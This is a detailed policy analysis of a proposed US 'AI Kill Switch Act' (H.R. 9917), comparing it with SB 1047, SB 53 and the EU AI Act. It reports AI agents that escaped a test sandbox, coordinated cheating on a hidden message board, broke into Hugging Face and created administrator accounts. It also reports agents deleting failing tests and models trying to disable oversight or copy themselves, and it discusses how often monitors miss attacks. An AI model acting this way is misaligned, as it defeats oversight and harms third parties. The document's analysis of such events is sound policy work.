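The Secretary could consider the framework, decide that it was too expensive and require only the four basic capabilities. Developers might then have fewer options in an emergency. Suppose a hosted model that hospitals use to write patient notes starts using its internet access to probe other companies' computers. The best response might be to disable its internet access and leave the model running. Without a way to do that, the developer could only stop the model for everyone or cut off customers one at a time.

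The last measure would be the most useful to customers such as the island's electricity company. A developer could keep an earlier version of its model ready and switch customers to it within minutes, but the developer could not provide the conventional controller that the island needs.

The framework would apply when there was evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident, before any incident had happened. But the clause only requires companies to be able to take the graduated measures, so a company could have all of them ready and decide not to use any before an incident.

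### What counts as a covered incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

| Kind of incident | Does anyone have to suffer harm? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology | No |
| Conduct by the technology that its developer or operator did not intend | Yes: at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
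| Concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| A loss-of-control scenario | No |

The damage threshold is $100 million, compared with $500 million in SB 1047 and $1 billion in the state laws. The draft requires that the conduct be unintended by "a developer or operator", so misuse by a customer would probably qualify. For example, a criminal might use a hosted model to break into payment systems and cause $150 million of damage without the developer intending the attack.

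The draft does not specify who must carry out the sabotage in the first category, so an employee who disabled the shutdown software to keep a product online could cause a covered incident even if the model had worked as intended.

Loss of control is the broadest category. It means that the technology pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, "including" when the technology:

- disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context;
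- changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission;
- subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- gains access to its own weights without permission.

The word "including" suggests that these are examples. If so, an AI system that pursues any unintended goal meets the definition of a loss-of-control scenario. AI agents sometimes delete a failing test instead of fixing the fault it found, pursuing the goal of passing the tests when the operator wanted working software. Read literally, the bill would require the company to report this to the Department of Homeland Security.

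Nobody can observe a model's goals directly, and the draft does not explain how the Secretary should determine what they are. A simple mistake can look much like pursuing the wrong goal. The definition is still narrower than the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, and Congress could narrow it further by making the four examples an exhaustive list.

All four kinds of incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. If an agent breaks out of a test and into another company's network, as happened at Hugging Face, the government could argue that the break-in was outside the controlled environment. The developer could answer that the agent was still carrying out its test. The phrase "other structured testing" would help the developer, because the draft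 does not define it or require such testing to take place in a controlled environment.

### Why the incident must already have happened

Under the draft, the Secretary has to determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so a dangerous ability is not enough. The Secretary could not order a model off the market just because its developer found that it could guide a chemist through making a nerve agent. Some accounts suggest a wider power. Lieu's office describes an authority over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Politico refers to models that the government "deems too dangerous".

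The Secretary can act only after an incident "has occurred", but three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. For example, the Secretary could act at once if a model falsified its activity logs to hide what it was doing, even if it had not hurt anyone.

The omission of theft is more serious. An outsider stealing a model's weights is not one of the four kinds of incident, because the draft covers only a technology that gains access to its own weights. The Secretary could not act until the stolen copy itself caused a covered incident. Even then, an order could bind only a covered entity, and a thief running the copy in secret would be unlikely to be one.

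### A shutdown order step by step

1. **Determination.** The Secretary, through CISA's director, determines that a covered incident has occurred. The draft sets no standard of proof and does not require a hearing first.
2. **Consultation.** The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither has to agree.
3. **Order.** The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".
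4. **Compliance.** As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how the system ran), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order.
5. **Verification.** CISA checks through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
6. **Report to Congress.** The Secretary reports the determination, the actions ordered and the company's name. The draft sets no deadline.

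Anadolu Agency notes that the government would get no direct access to the company's servers, so the company would have to carry out the order itself.

The order "may include" any of the four basic capabilities, wording that also allows other measures. The Secretary could therefore order a company to throttle a model even if no rule had required the company to have that ability. If it had no way to throttle the model, the company could not comply until its engineers built one.

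The draft requires an emergency order to be proportionate to the incident, but does not mention the damage that the shutdown itself might cause. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the clause on emergency orders does not repeat that requirement. A sensible official would check which hospitals and electricity companies depended on a model before stopping it, and a court might expect this, although the text does not clearly require it.

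Preserving the weights lets investigators run the model in isolation and find out what went wrong. It also leaves a copy that someone could steal, and the draft does not require any particular security for it.

The draft also does not specify how an order ends. A FRONTIER Act order would lapse after a fixed period, but an order under H.R. 9917 could remain in force until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. A company that had fixed the fault would have no formal way to ask for permission to restart.

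### Challenging an order

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide. If the Secretary did not answer, the petition would fail automatically.

The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order within 60 days. If the Secretary issued an order at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, the deadlines would be:

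- noon on Wednesday 3 March for the company's petition;
- Monday 8 March for the Secretary's answer to a petition filed on the last day;
- Friday 30 April for the application to the court.

The draft does not require the company to petition the Secretary before going to court, so the company could do both on the first day. The draft also does not prevent the court from suspending the order while the case is pending. A judge might hear the company's case sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, which would delay most court review until the final order.

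Only the company that received the order has these rights. A hospital that lost its software because of a shutdown could not petition the Secretary or seek review in the D.C. Circuit under the bill, even if it had a better reason than the developer to object.

### Reports to the government

A covered entity would have to report a covered incident, such as an agent falsifying its logs, to the Secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have.

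The department could learn of an incident earlier from the press, another agency or an employee. It could also issue subpoenas and investigate, including outside the United States where other law allows. But the 15 days start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. The draft does not require companies to monitor their systems, so a company that looked less carefully would have less to report.

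The broad definition of loss of control could also lead to too many reports. A careful company with millions of users might find unintended goals every day. If it reported them all, CISA would have to pick out the few dangerous cases from thousands of trivial ones.

The public would see little of this information. Nonpublic material that companies submit would be exempt from federal and state freedom of information laws.

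### Penalties

The maximum penalty would be $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation, such as not having a shutdown capability or failing to report an incident. For a violation of the emergency provisions, it would be $20 million a day. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the larger figure as a limit "per violation", which greatly understates it:

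- a year without a shutdown capability: 365 × $2 million = $730 million
- 30 days of defying an order: 30 × $20 million = $600 million

At the maximum penalty of $20 million a day, 25 days of defiance could cost a company that only just met the $500 million revenue test a full year's revenue from the model. The largest companies would be less affected. If a model earned more than $7.3 billion a year, its daily revenue would exceed the maximum penalty, though the company would also have other costs to pay.

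The Secretary could impose a penalty only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The amount would depend on factors such as the seriousness of the violation, the company's degree of fault, its good-faith efforts and whether the company itself had disclosed the violation. The draft contains no criminal penalties.

A court order would be a stronger threat than a fine to a company willing to pay. The Secretary could refer an actual or expected violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal district court for "appropriate relief". A judge could order the company to stop the model and punish the company for contempt if it refused.

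Under subsection (e), a trivial violation, or one caused by a "technical defect", does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable for a missing date on a form, but a bug in the shutdown software is also a technical defect. If the switch failed during an emergency and the company repaired it three weeks later, the company could argue that it had never broken the law. A company that never tested its switch would not discover the defect until it needed to use the switch. The exception would be safer if it excluded any failure that delayed compliance with a shutdown order.

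### What the bill leaves out

H.R. 9917 would not require any company to test a model for dangerous abilities, before or after release. It also lacks SB 1047's yearly audit. CISA would have to check that a company had carried out a shutdown order. It could also investigate, but it would not have to check beforehand that the switch worked.

Penalties would go to the government. The bill provides no compensation for people or businesses harmed by an AI system, and it does not let them sue a company for violating the bill. The hospital whose records an agent deleted would have to rely on ordinary state law, such as negligence. The company's failure to keep the required shutdown capability could support the hospital's case.

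The draft also does not address losses caused by a shutdown. A paying customer who lost access because of an order might claim that the developer had broken its contract. Courts often excuse a company that stops performing a contract because the government ordered it to, but the outcome would depend largely on the contract and on whether the company's own carelessness had led to the order.

The bill has no preemption clause, so California, New York and Illinois could keep their laws on frontier models, and a state could pass its own shutdown requirement. A developer covered by both New York's law and H.R. 9917 might have to report the same event to New York within 72 hours and to the federal government within 15 days. The federal act would override state law only where the two conflicted, for instance if a state court ordered a company to keep a model running after the Secretary had ordered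 the company to shut it down.

### Where the bill stands

The House Homeland Security Committee received the bill in July and had not advanced it by 26 November. PolicyRisk listed 12 cosponsors as of 19 October: ten Democrats and the Republicans Nathaniel Moran and Anna Paulina Luna.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. He said on 9 November that this "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. On 1 December, Representative Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, said that ten legislative days remained, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Broadband and AI Videos Coming Online* (2026).

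The bill's sponsors will be in a stronger position if they have to reintroduce it. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. Lau and colleagues report that Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Democrats will have a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

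No senator appears to have introduced a companion to H.R. 9917. The nearest Senate bill is the AI Emergency Button Act from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy rejected the idea because he thought another study could cause more delay.

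## The dispute over a federal shutdown power

Congressman Ted Lieu and Moran based their case for the AI Kill Switch Act on two events in the summer of 2026. In July, they learned that agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had cut off every user. Lieu said the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", but it might not have covered the break-in and almost certainly would not have covered the Anthropic case.

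### How the agents reached Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could attack computer systems, OpenAI ran them as agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access, and could fetch software only through a server inside the company. OpenAI described what happened next in a technical report on 26 August.

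On 8 July, agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that server's software. They inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the exercises. They used login credentials that other people had exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its website and to download four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

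An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part, though without its usual safeguards.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the exercises, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so their account leaves out the earlier warnings and most of the company's response.

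OpenAI's own report covers both:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a security tool flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the software server. They took it offline, and hacking tests resumed two days later.
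- **11 to 13 July:** agents compromised Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 and 20 July:** a new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion. It stopped the ExploitGym tests and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.
- **23 to 29 July:** OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model's whole family, then found another version still running and stopped that too.

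Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems before OpenAI contacted the company about it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### Whether the bill covers an escape from a test

TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* and Anadolu both noted that the Hugging Face breach might not have counted as a covered incident under H.R. 9917, because the bill has an exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing." The agents were still trying to pass a test, ExploitGym, when they broke in.

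The opposite reading relies on the bill's requirement that red-teaming take place in a controlled environment. Hugging Face's servers were outside OpenAI's control, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. On this reading, the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the sandbox. Their later actions could then count as a loss-of-control scenario, since OpenAI called them unintended.

The words "other structured testing" would help OpenAI less than they seem to. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific item before it, so a judge could conclude that other testing must also be controlled. That interpretation is probably better, because otherwise a developer could escape the law by running its most dangerous models only in tests. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts outside the environment its developer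 has authorised.

The bill might more easily cover an earlier and much smaller event. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. The testing exclusion might not apply, because training is not obviously testing, but the government would still have to show that the agent was pursuing an unintended goal.

The reporting duty could have mattered more than the power to issue orders. If the activity staff noticed around 26 May had been a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A shutdown order based on what OpenAI learned on 20 July would have come after the attack ended and probably after the company stopped the tests.

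### How Anthropic's models went offline in June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for selected partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The requirement applied both in the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

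Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company later learned more about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. Its other models stayed available.

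On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, a figure from Fortune (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, just under three weeks after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models for testing and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

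Anthropic maintained that the original danger was small. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. These are the company's own results, and it had an interest in showing that the danger was small.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately that a particular export needs a licence. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model.

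The letter cited a statute on emerging technologies and a regulation on military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several weaknesses in this legal basis. The regulation covers military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals in general. The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available.

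It is harder to say whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A customer in Paris sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

Its best counterargument is that a foreign laboratory could use the model's answers to train a rival by distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But under the same export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as exporting its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay reasonably asks why the chance of copying a model should count for more.

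Anthropic could apply for licences, but according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the order would last until Commerce sent another letter. The order was also difficult to challenge in court, because section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts most decisions under the export statute from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

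Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the order went beyond what export-control law allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

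In practice, the government could already force a hosted model offline, at least until a judge stopped it. But export controls are a poor substitute for a shutdown order. The June restriction cut off everyone only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. A company with reliable identity checks could have kept serving Americans. It is also unclear whether a licence requirement would have stopped OpenAI's American staff from running the July tests on the company's own servers in the United States.

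H.R. 9917 would fill that gap but would not replace the power Commerce used in June. Under the bill, a report that someone can get around a model's safeguards is not a covered incident. The bill also does not change the export statute, so Commerce could send the same kind of letter again.

### The case for the bill

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a system that escapes human control. He is right about current US law on frontier models. Anthropic showed in June that a company could withdraw hosted models worldwide on the day it received an order, but US law does not require other developers to be able to do the same. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a "commonsense safeguard".

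Other supporters stress national security. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, pointed to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI said the government needed the power to shut down AI systems that threaten national security, though he thought superintelligent AI would require further measures.

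The bill's opponents expect it to slow innovation. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, expects it to speed innovation up, and compares a shutdown capability to a car's brakes. He says that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. This is plausible for a hospital choosing between two agents, but Beall offered no evidence. His argument is also a stronger reason for developers to build a switch voluntarily than for the government to have the power to order its use.

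Lieu's office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result is weak evidence of whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* describes the bill as a hasty reaction to a single incident. According to The Decoder, METR has since documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Many of these cases would not justify a shutdown (a faked result may harm nobody), but they make it hard to treat the July breach as an isolated event.

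### Whether anyone could act in time

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told *Reason* that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July attack on Hugging Face supports his view, because it ended six days before OpenAI received the alert that led to its discovery. Homeland Security would have had nothing to act on while the attack was happening.

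Better monitoring would help, but monitoring is far from reliable. Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks, ten times each, against the automated monitoring described in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. The system caught only 8 of the attacks every time and missed half of the attacks every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These attacks were meant to be difficult, so the figures do not show how often the system would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

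A model might also interfere with the switch. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats as science fiction the idea that an AI could change the passwords on its servers and lock out its operators. OpenAI staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the company's agents had created, though the agents did not lock anyone out. A shutdown system would be safer if it did not depend on accounts and servers that an agent might take over. H.R. 9917 does not require that separation, though the Secretary could probably require it by rule.

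Supporters can answer that many failures unfold more slowly than the attack did. Agents had administrator access to OpenAI's software server for more than a week before the company took it offline on 5 July. Staff could have stopped the tests in that time if they had understood what they were seeing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several such warnings and failed to act on them.

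A federal order would be most useful if a developer knew about a continuing danger and refused to stop its model. In July, OpenAI was slow to react because it had not recognised the danger, not because it refused to act. A stronger kill switch would not have corrected that failure.

### A minimum that companies might stop at

Thierer also fears that a federal rule would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the law required instead of competing to be safer. He compares AI with commercial drones, arguing that years of approvals and paperwork held back American companies while China came to dominate the market.

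The comparison with drones is weak because H.R. 9917 does not require anyone's approval before a company releases a model. A developer could go beyond the required capabilities, and customers could still prefer the safer product. Some companies are already building shutdown tools, including MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, which has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that targets the resources AI agents depend on.

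His concern about a false baseline is more persuasive. Because the bill sets no time limit and requires no drills, a company could build a switch that passes inspection but fails when hundreds of agents are running. Its managers might then trust the switch and spend less on monitoring. Regular tests with a published time limit would reduce this risk. Dropping the switch requirement would let companies operate without one, and competition on safety did not prevent the July breach.

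### The risk of political use

A power to shut down AI would also give the government power over speech and business. Thierer called a government-mandated switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". *Reason* notes that backers of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" abandoned it partly because it could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

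The June order made this concern more concrete. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described the order as a letter without standards, based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted for political reasons, but Commerce explained so little at the time that outsiders could not easily rule that out.

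H.R. 9917 would restrain officials more than the export rules did. The Secretary would have to identify an incident that had already occurred, choose a proportionate response and report to Congress, and the company could challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit. These limits are real improvements if the alternative is another letter like the one in June.

They might not stop a determined official, though. The bill's definition of loss of control is so broad that a Secretary who wanted to punish a large developer could probably find a qualifying incident. Commerce would also keep its existing power, so an administration could choose whichever procedure imposed fewer limits. Congress could reduce both risks by narrowing the definition, requiring independent technical advice before or soon after an order, and making the new procedure the only way to shut down a model on safety grounds.

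### Customers who lose a model

Legion said Fable 5 was integral to building and running its product, and each day without the model reduced the company's chances of survival, according to TechSpot. Fable 5 had been available for only three days. A company that had relied on a model for two years would have built far more around it.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that businesses keep a second system ready to take over. Greenberg Traurig noted in June that Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 was still available, but warned that a customer might need to check contracts, data rules and performance before switching. A law firm could make the switch in a weekend, while a hospital that had tested only one model for use with patients might need months.

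Security teams, which use these models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, may be among those who lose access. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the June restrictions, according to HEAL Security.

These costs are a reason to shut down as little as possible. In June, a filter for one type of request eventually replaced a ban on two entire models. If Commerce had ordered that filter first and allowed a few days to build it, most customers might not have noticed. The ban would have been easier to justify if someone had been using the flaw to attack a power grid. H.R. 9917 allows narrower orders, but it does not require developers to prepare for them or the Secretary to try them first.

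### Models beyond the reach of an order

Thierer told *Reason* that "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems." He thinks the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage without removing the danger. Anthropic's tests in June support the second point. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and reproduce the demonstration, so anyone who could use Kimi still had that ability after Fable 5 was switched off.

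The availability of foreign models is a weaker objection to a shutdown when an American company has a clear lead. If its model can do something no other model can, stopping it takes that ability away from most users until a rival catches up. The existence of foreign models also does not excuse a company from stopping its own agent while the agent is breaking into a hospital's computers.

Open-weight models limit a shutdown order in the same way. The earlier dispute over SB 1047 showed how hard it is to write a shutdown duty that does not require developers to recall copies they no longer control. But copies that no one centrally controls can also be useful in an emergency. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face used its own open models while containing the July intrusion and reconstructing what had happened. A government order against a hosted model could not have disabled those models.

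Politico wrote that other governments had become more wary of Washington's apparent control over the American models they use. If foreign customers respond by switching to Chinese or open-weight models, a shutdown power could end up covering fewer systems. Clear limits on the power might reassure some of them, but a European hospital using an American model would still depend on decisions made in Washington.

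### What OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House have said

OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House do not appear to have taken public positions on H.R. 9917. Anthropic has come closest. While objecting to the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

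Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an essay that month that the government should be able to block or deter the deployment of a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. H.R. 9917 does not provide for outside assessment or for action before an incident, so his argument supports a different kind of power from the one in the bill. OpenAI's plan after the breach focuses on its own security, monitoring, training and incident response.

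The administration has restricted models without asking Congress for a kill switch. Besides the order to Anthropic, it asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to DW. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to a Reuters report cited by Politico. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill the day after that report.

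## The same incidents under each law

SB 1047, the EU AI Act, SB 53 and H.R. 9917 differ on who can stop an AI system and what has to happen first.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU AI Act | SB 53 | H.R. 9917 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Required before training starts | Required in high-risk systems "as appropriate and proportionate"; no express duty for general-purpose models | Not required | Required of large companies that sell access to a covered model |
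| Who can order a stop | A court, if the Attorney General sues | National authorities for systems; the Commission for general-purpose models | Nobody | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger for the order | A violation of the bill | For systems, usually a risk and a breach; for models, a "necessary and appropriate" measure | None | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Training | Covered | Developers must manage risks from development, but withdrawal and recall concern models on the market | Reporting duties apply, but nobody can halt a run | Not expressly covered |
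| Open weights | Shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls; duty of care goes further | Systemic-risk duties apply; a recall cannot delete downloaded copies | Publishing weights counts as deployment | Probably covered only if a company also sells hosted access |
| Testing duty | Yes, before release and most internal use | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No set tests; large developers publish summaries of their own assessments | None |
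| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger | 15 days |
| Who pays for harm | The developer, if the Attorney General wins damages or a victim proves negligence | Whoever is liable under national law or, for individuals' claims, the product liability rules | Whoever is liable under existing law | Whoever is liable under existing law |

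The three incidents below are invented and take place in March 2028, when the EU's high-risk duties will cover systems that help run electricity networks. Each is analyzed as if SB 1047 and H.R. 9917 were in force with their original thresholds.

The same Californian developer built the model in each case. Each of its models cost $200 million in computing power, enough for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations on the hypothetical chip used earlier. The company has annual turnover of $20 billion, earned well over $500 million from each of its hosted models in 2027 and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The businesses affected operate in both California and the EU, so any of the four laws could apply.

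### A hosted model disobeys a network operator

An electricity company uses a system built on the developer's hosted model to control switches on its network. The company installed it in January 2028, too late for the EU's exemption for older systems. At noon on Monday 6 March, a repair crew is working on a line, and the operator tells the system to leave that line disconnected. The system sends a command to reconnect it anyway. A mechanical lock blocks the command, so the crew is safe and no customer loses power.

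The EU AI Act has the clearest rule on what to do in the next few minutes. Article 26, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires the electricity company to suspend the system if using it as instructed may create a risk. The company must also tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay. The operator should have a stop button or similar procedure. If the company kept the system running, the authority could order it to stop, but would normally have to evaluate the system first.

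The words "in accordance with the instructions" leave a gap in the duty to suspend use. Suppose the provider had told customers not to connect the system to switches near repair crews, and the electricity company had connected it anyway. The company would have broken its duty to follow the instructions, but the duty to suspend use would not literally apply, because the danger came from ignoring those instructions.

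Article 26 also requires the company to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. With a hosted model, many of the useful records are on the developer's servers. H.R. 9917 would require the developer to preserve its records, but only after it received an order.

The federal bill covers this near miss, at least on its face. Its examples of loss of control include disobeying an instruction "in a context relating to critical infrastructure", even if no damage results. The Secretary could therefore issue an order on Monday afternoon, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The sensible order would be to suspend the electricity company's account, which would stop the switching system without affecting the developer's other customers.

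The developer could dispute the order on two grounds. The example concerns instructions from a "developer or operator", and the U.S. Congress draft does not define "operator". Its clause on notifying customers mentions operators and users separately, so the developer could argue that the electricity company is only a user. The Secretary has a good answer, because the draft defines AI systems to include software that acts autonomously by using AI. On that reading, the switching system is itself a covered technology, and the electricity company operates it.

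The developer's better argument is that the model misread the instruction and was not pursuing a goal of its own. A single blocked command would be weak evidence for either explanation.

H.R. 9917 does not require anyone to stop anything until the Secretary acts. The developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, which would be by 21 March if it found out on the first day. But the bill does not require the electricity company to tell the developer about the incident.

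Under SB 1047, the deadline would be noon on Thursday 9 March if the developer learned of the event immediately. The developer would have to report the event only if it had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A danger to one repair crew is well short of mass casualties, but if the same fault could make the model reconnect lines at dozens of electricity companies, the developer would struggle to justify not reporting it.

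SB 1047 would also forbid the developer to keep offering the model if it now posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would initially decide whether the model posed that risk and whether the event met the shutdown conditions in its own protocol. If the developer got either decision wrong, the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene.

SB 53 would require nothing of the developer here beyond what it had promised in its framework. Nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer, so the near miss is not a critical safety incident, and the 24-hour warning does not apply. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators deliberately limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm.

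The electricity company could still report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires the office to let members of the public report incidents. The office must review reports from developers, but it can ignore reports from the public.

### An unreleased model breaks into another company

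The developer has finished training a new model but has not released it. On Monday, during a test of its hacking ability, the model gets out of its isolated environment, breaks into a payroll company and copies customer records. It also deletes entries from the log that the developer's staff use to monitor it. The staff notice at noon on Wednesday 8 March. The payroll company spends $3 million on repairs, and nobody is injured.

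The developer would face these deadlines, some of them only on a disputed reading of the law:

- **SB 1047:** noon on Saturday 11 March, if the break-in demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.
- **EU Code of Practice:** Monday 13 March, if the EU AI Act covers the model and this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.
- **SB 53:** Thursday 23 March, if the deletion of the log entries shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.
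- **H.R. 9917:** Thursday 23 March, if the exclusion for structured testing does not apply.

SB 1047 fits this case best because its duties begin before training. The developer would need a way to stop every copy it controlled, including those in the test. Forcing the developer to use it would be harder, because the ban on risky use exempts "reasonable evaluation". The Attorney General could argue that a hacking test is not reasonable if the test environment cannot contain the model. If a judge disagreed, the state could rely on the general duty to take reasonable care to prevent models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. In the California Legislature's final text, that duty has no exception for testing.

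Under H.R. 9917, the outcome depends on whether the testing exclusion applies, which is as open to dispute here as it was after the Hugging Face breach. The deleted log entries would not settle this, because the exclusion also covers concealment. If the exclusion stopped applying when the model left its environment, the Secretary could order the developer to stop the model that day, assuming the bill covers unreleased models.

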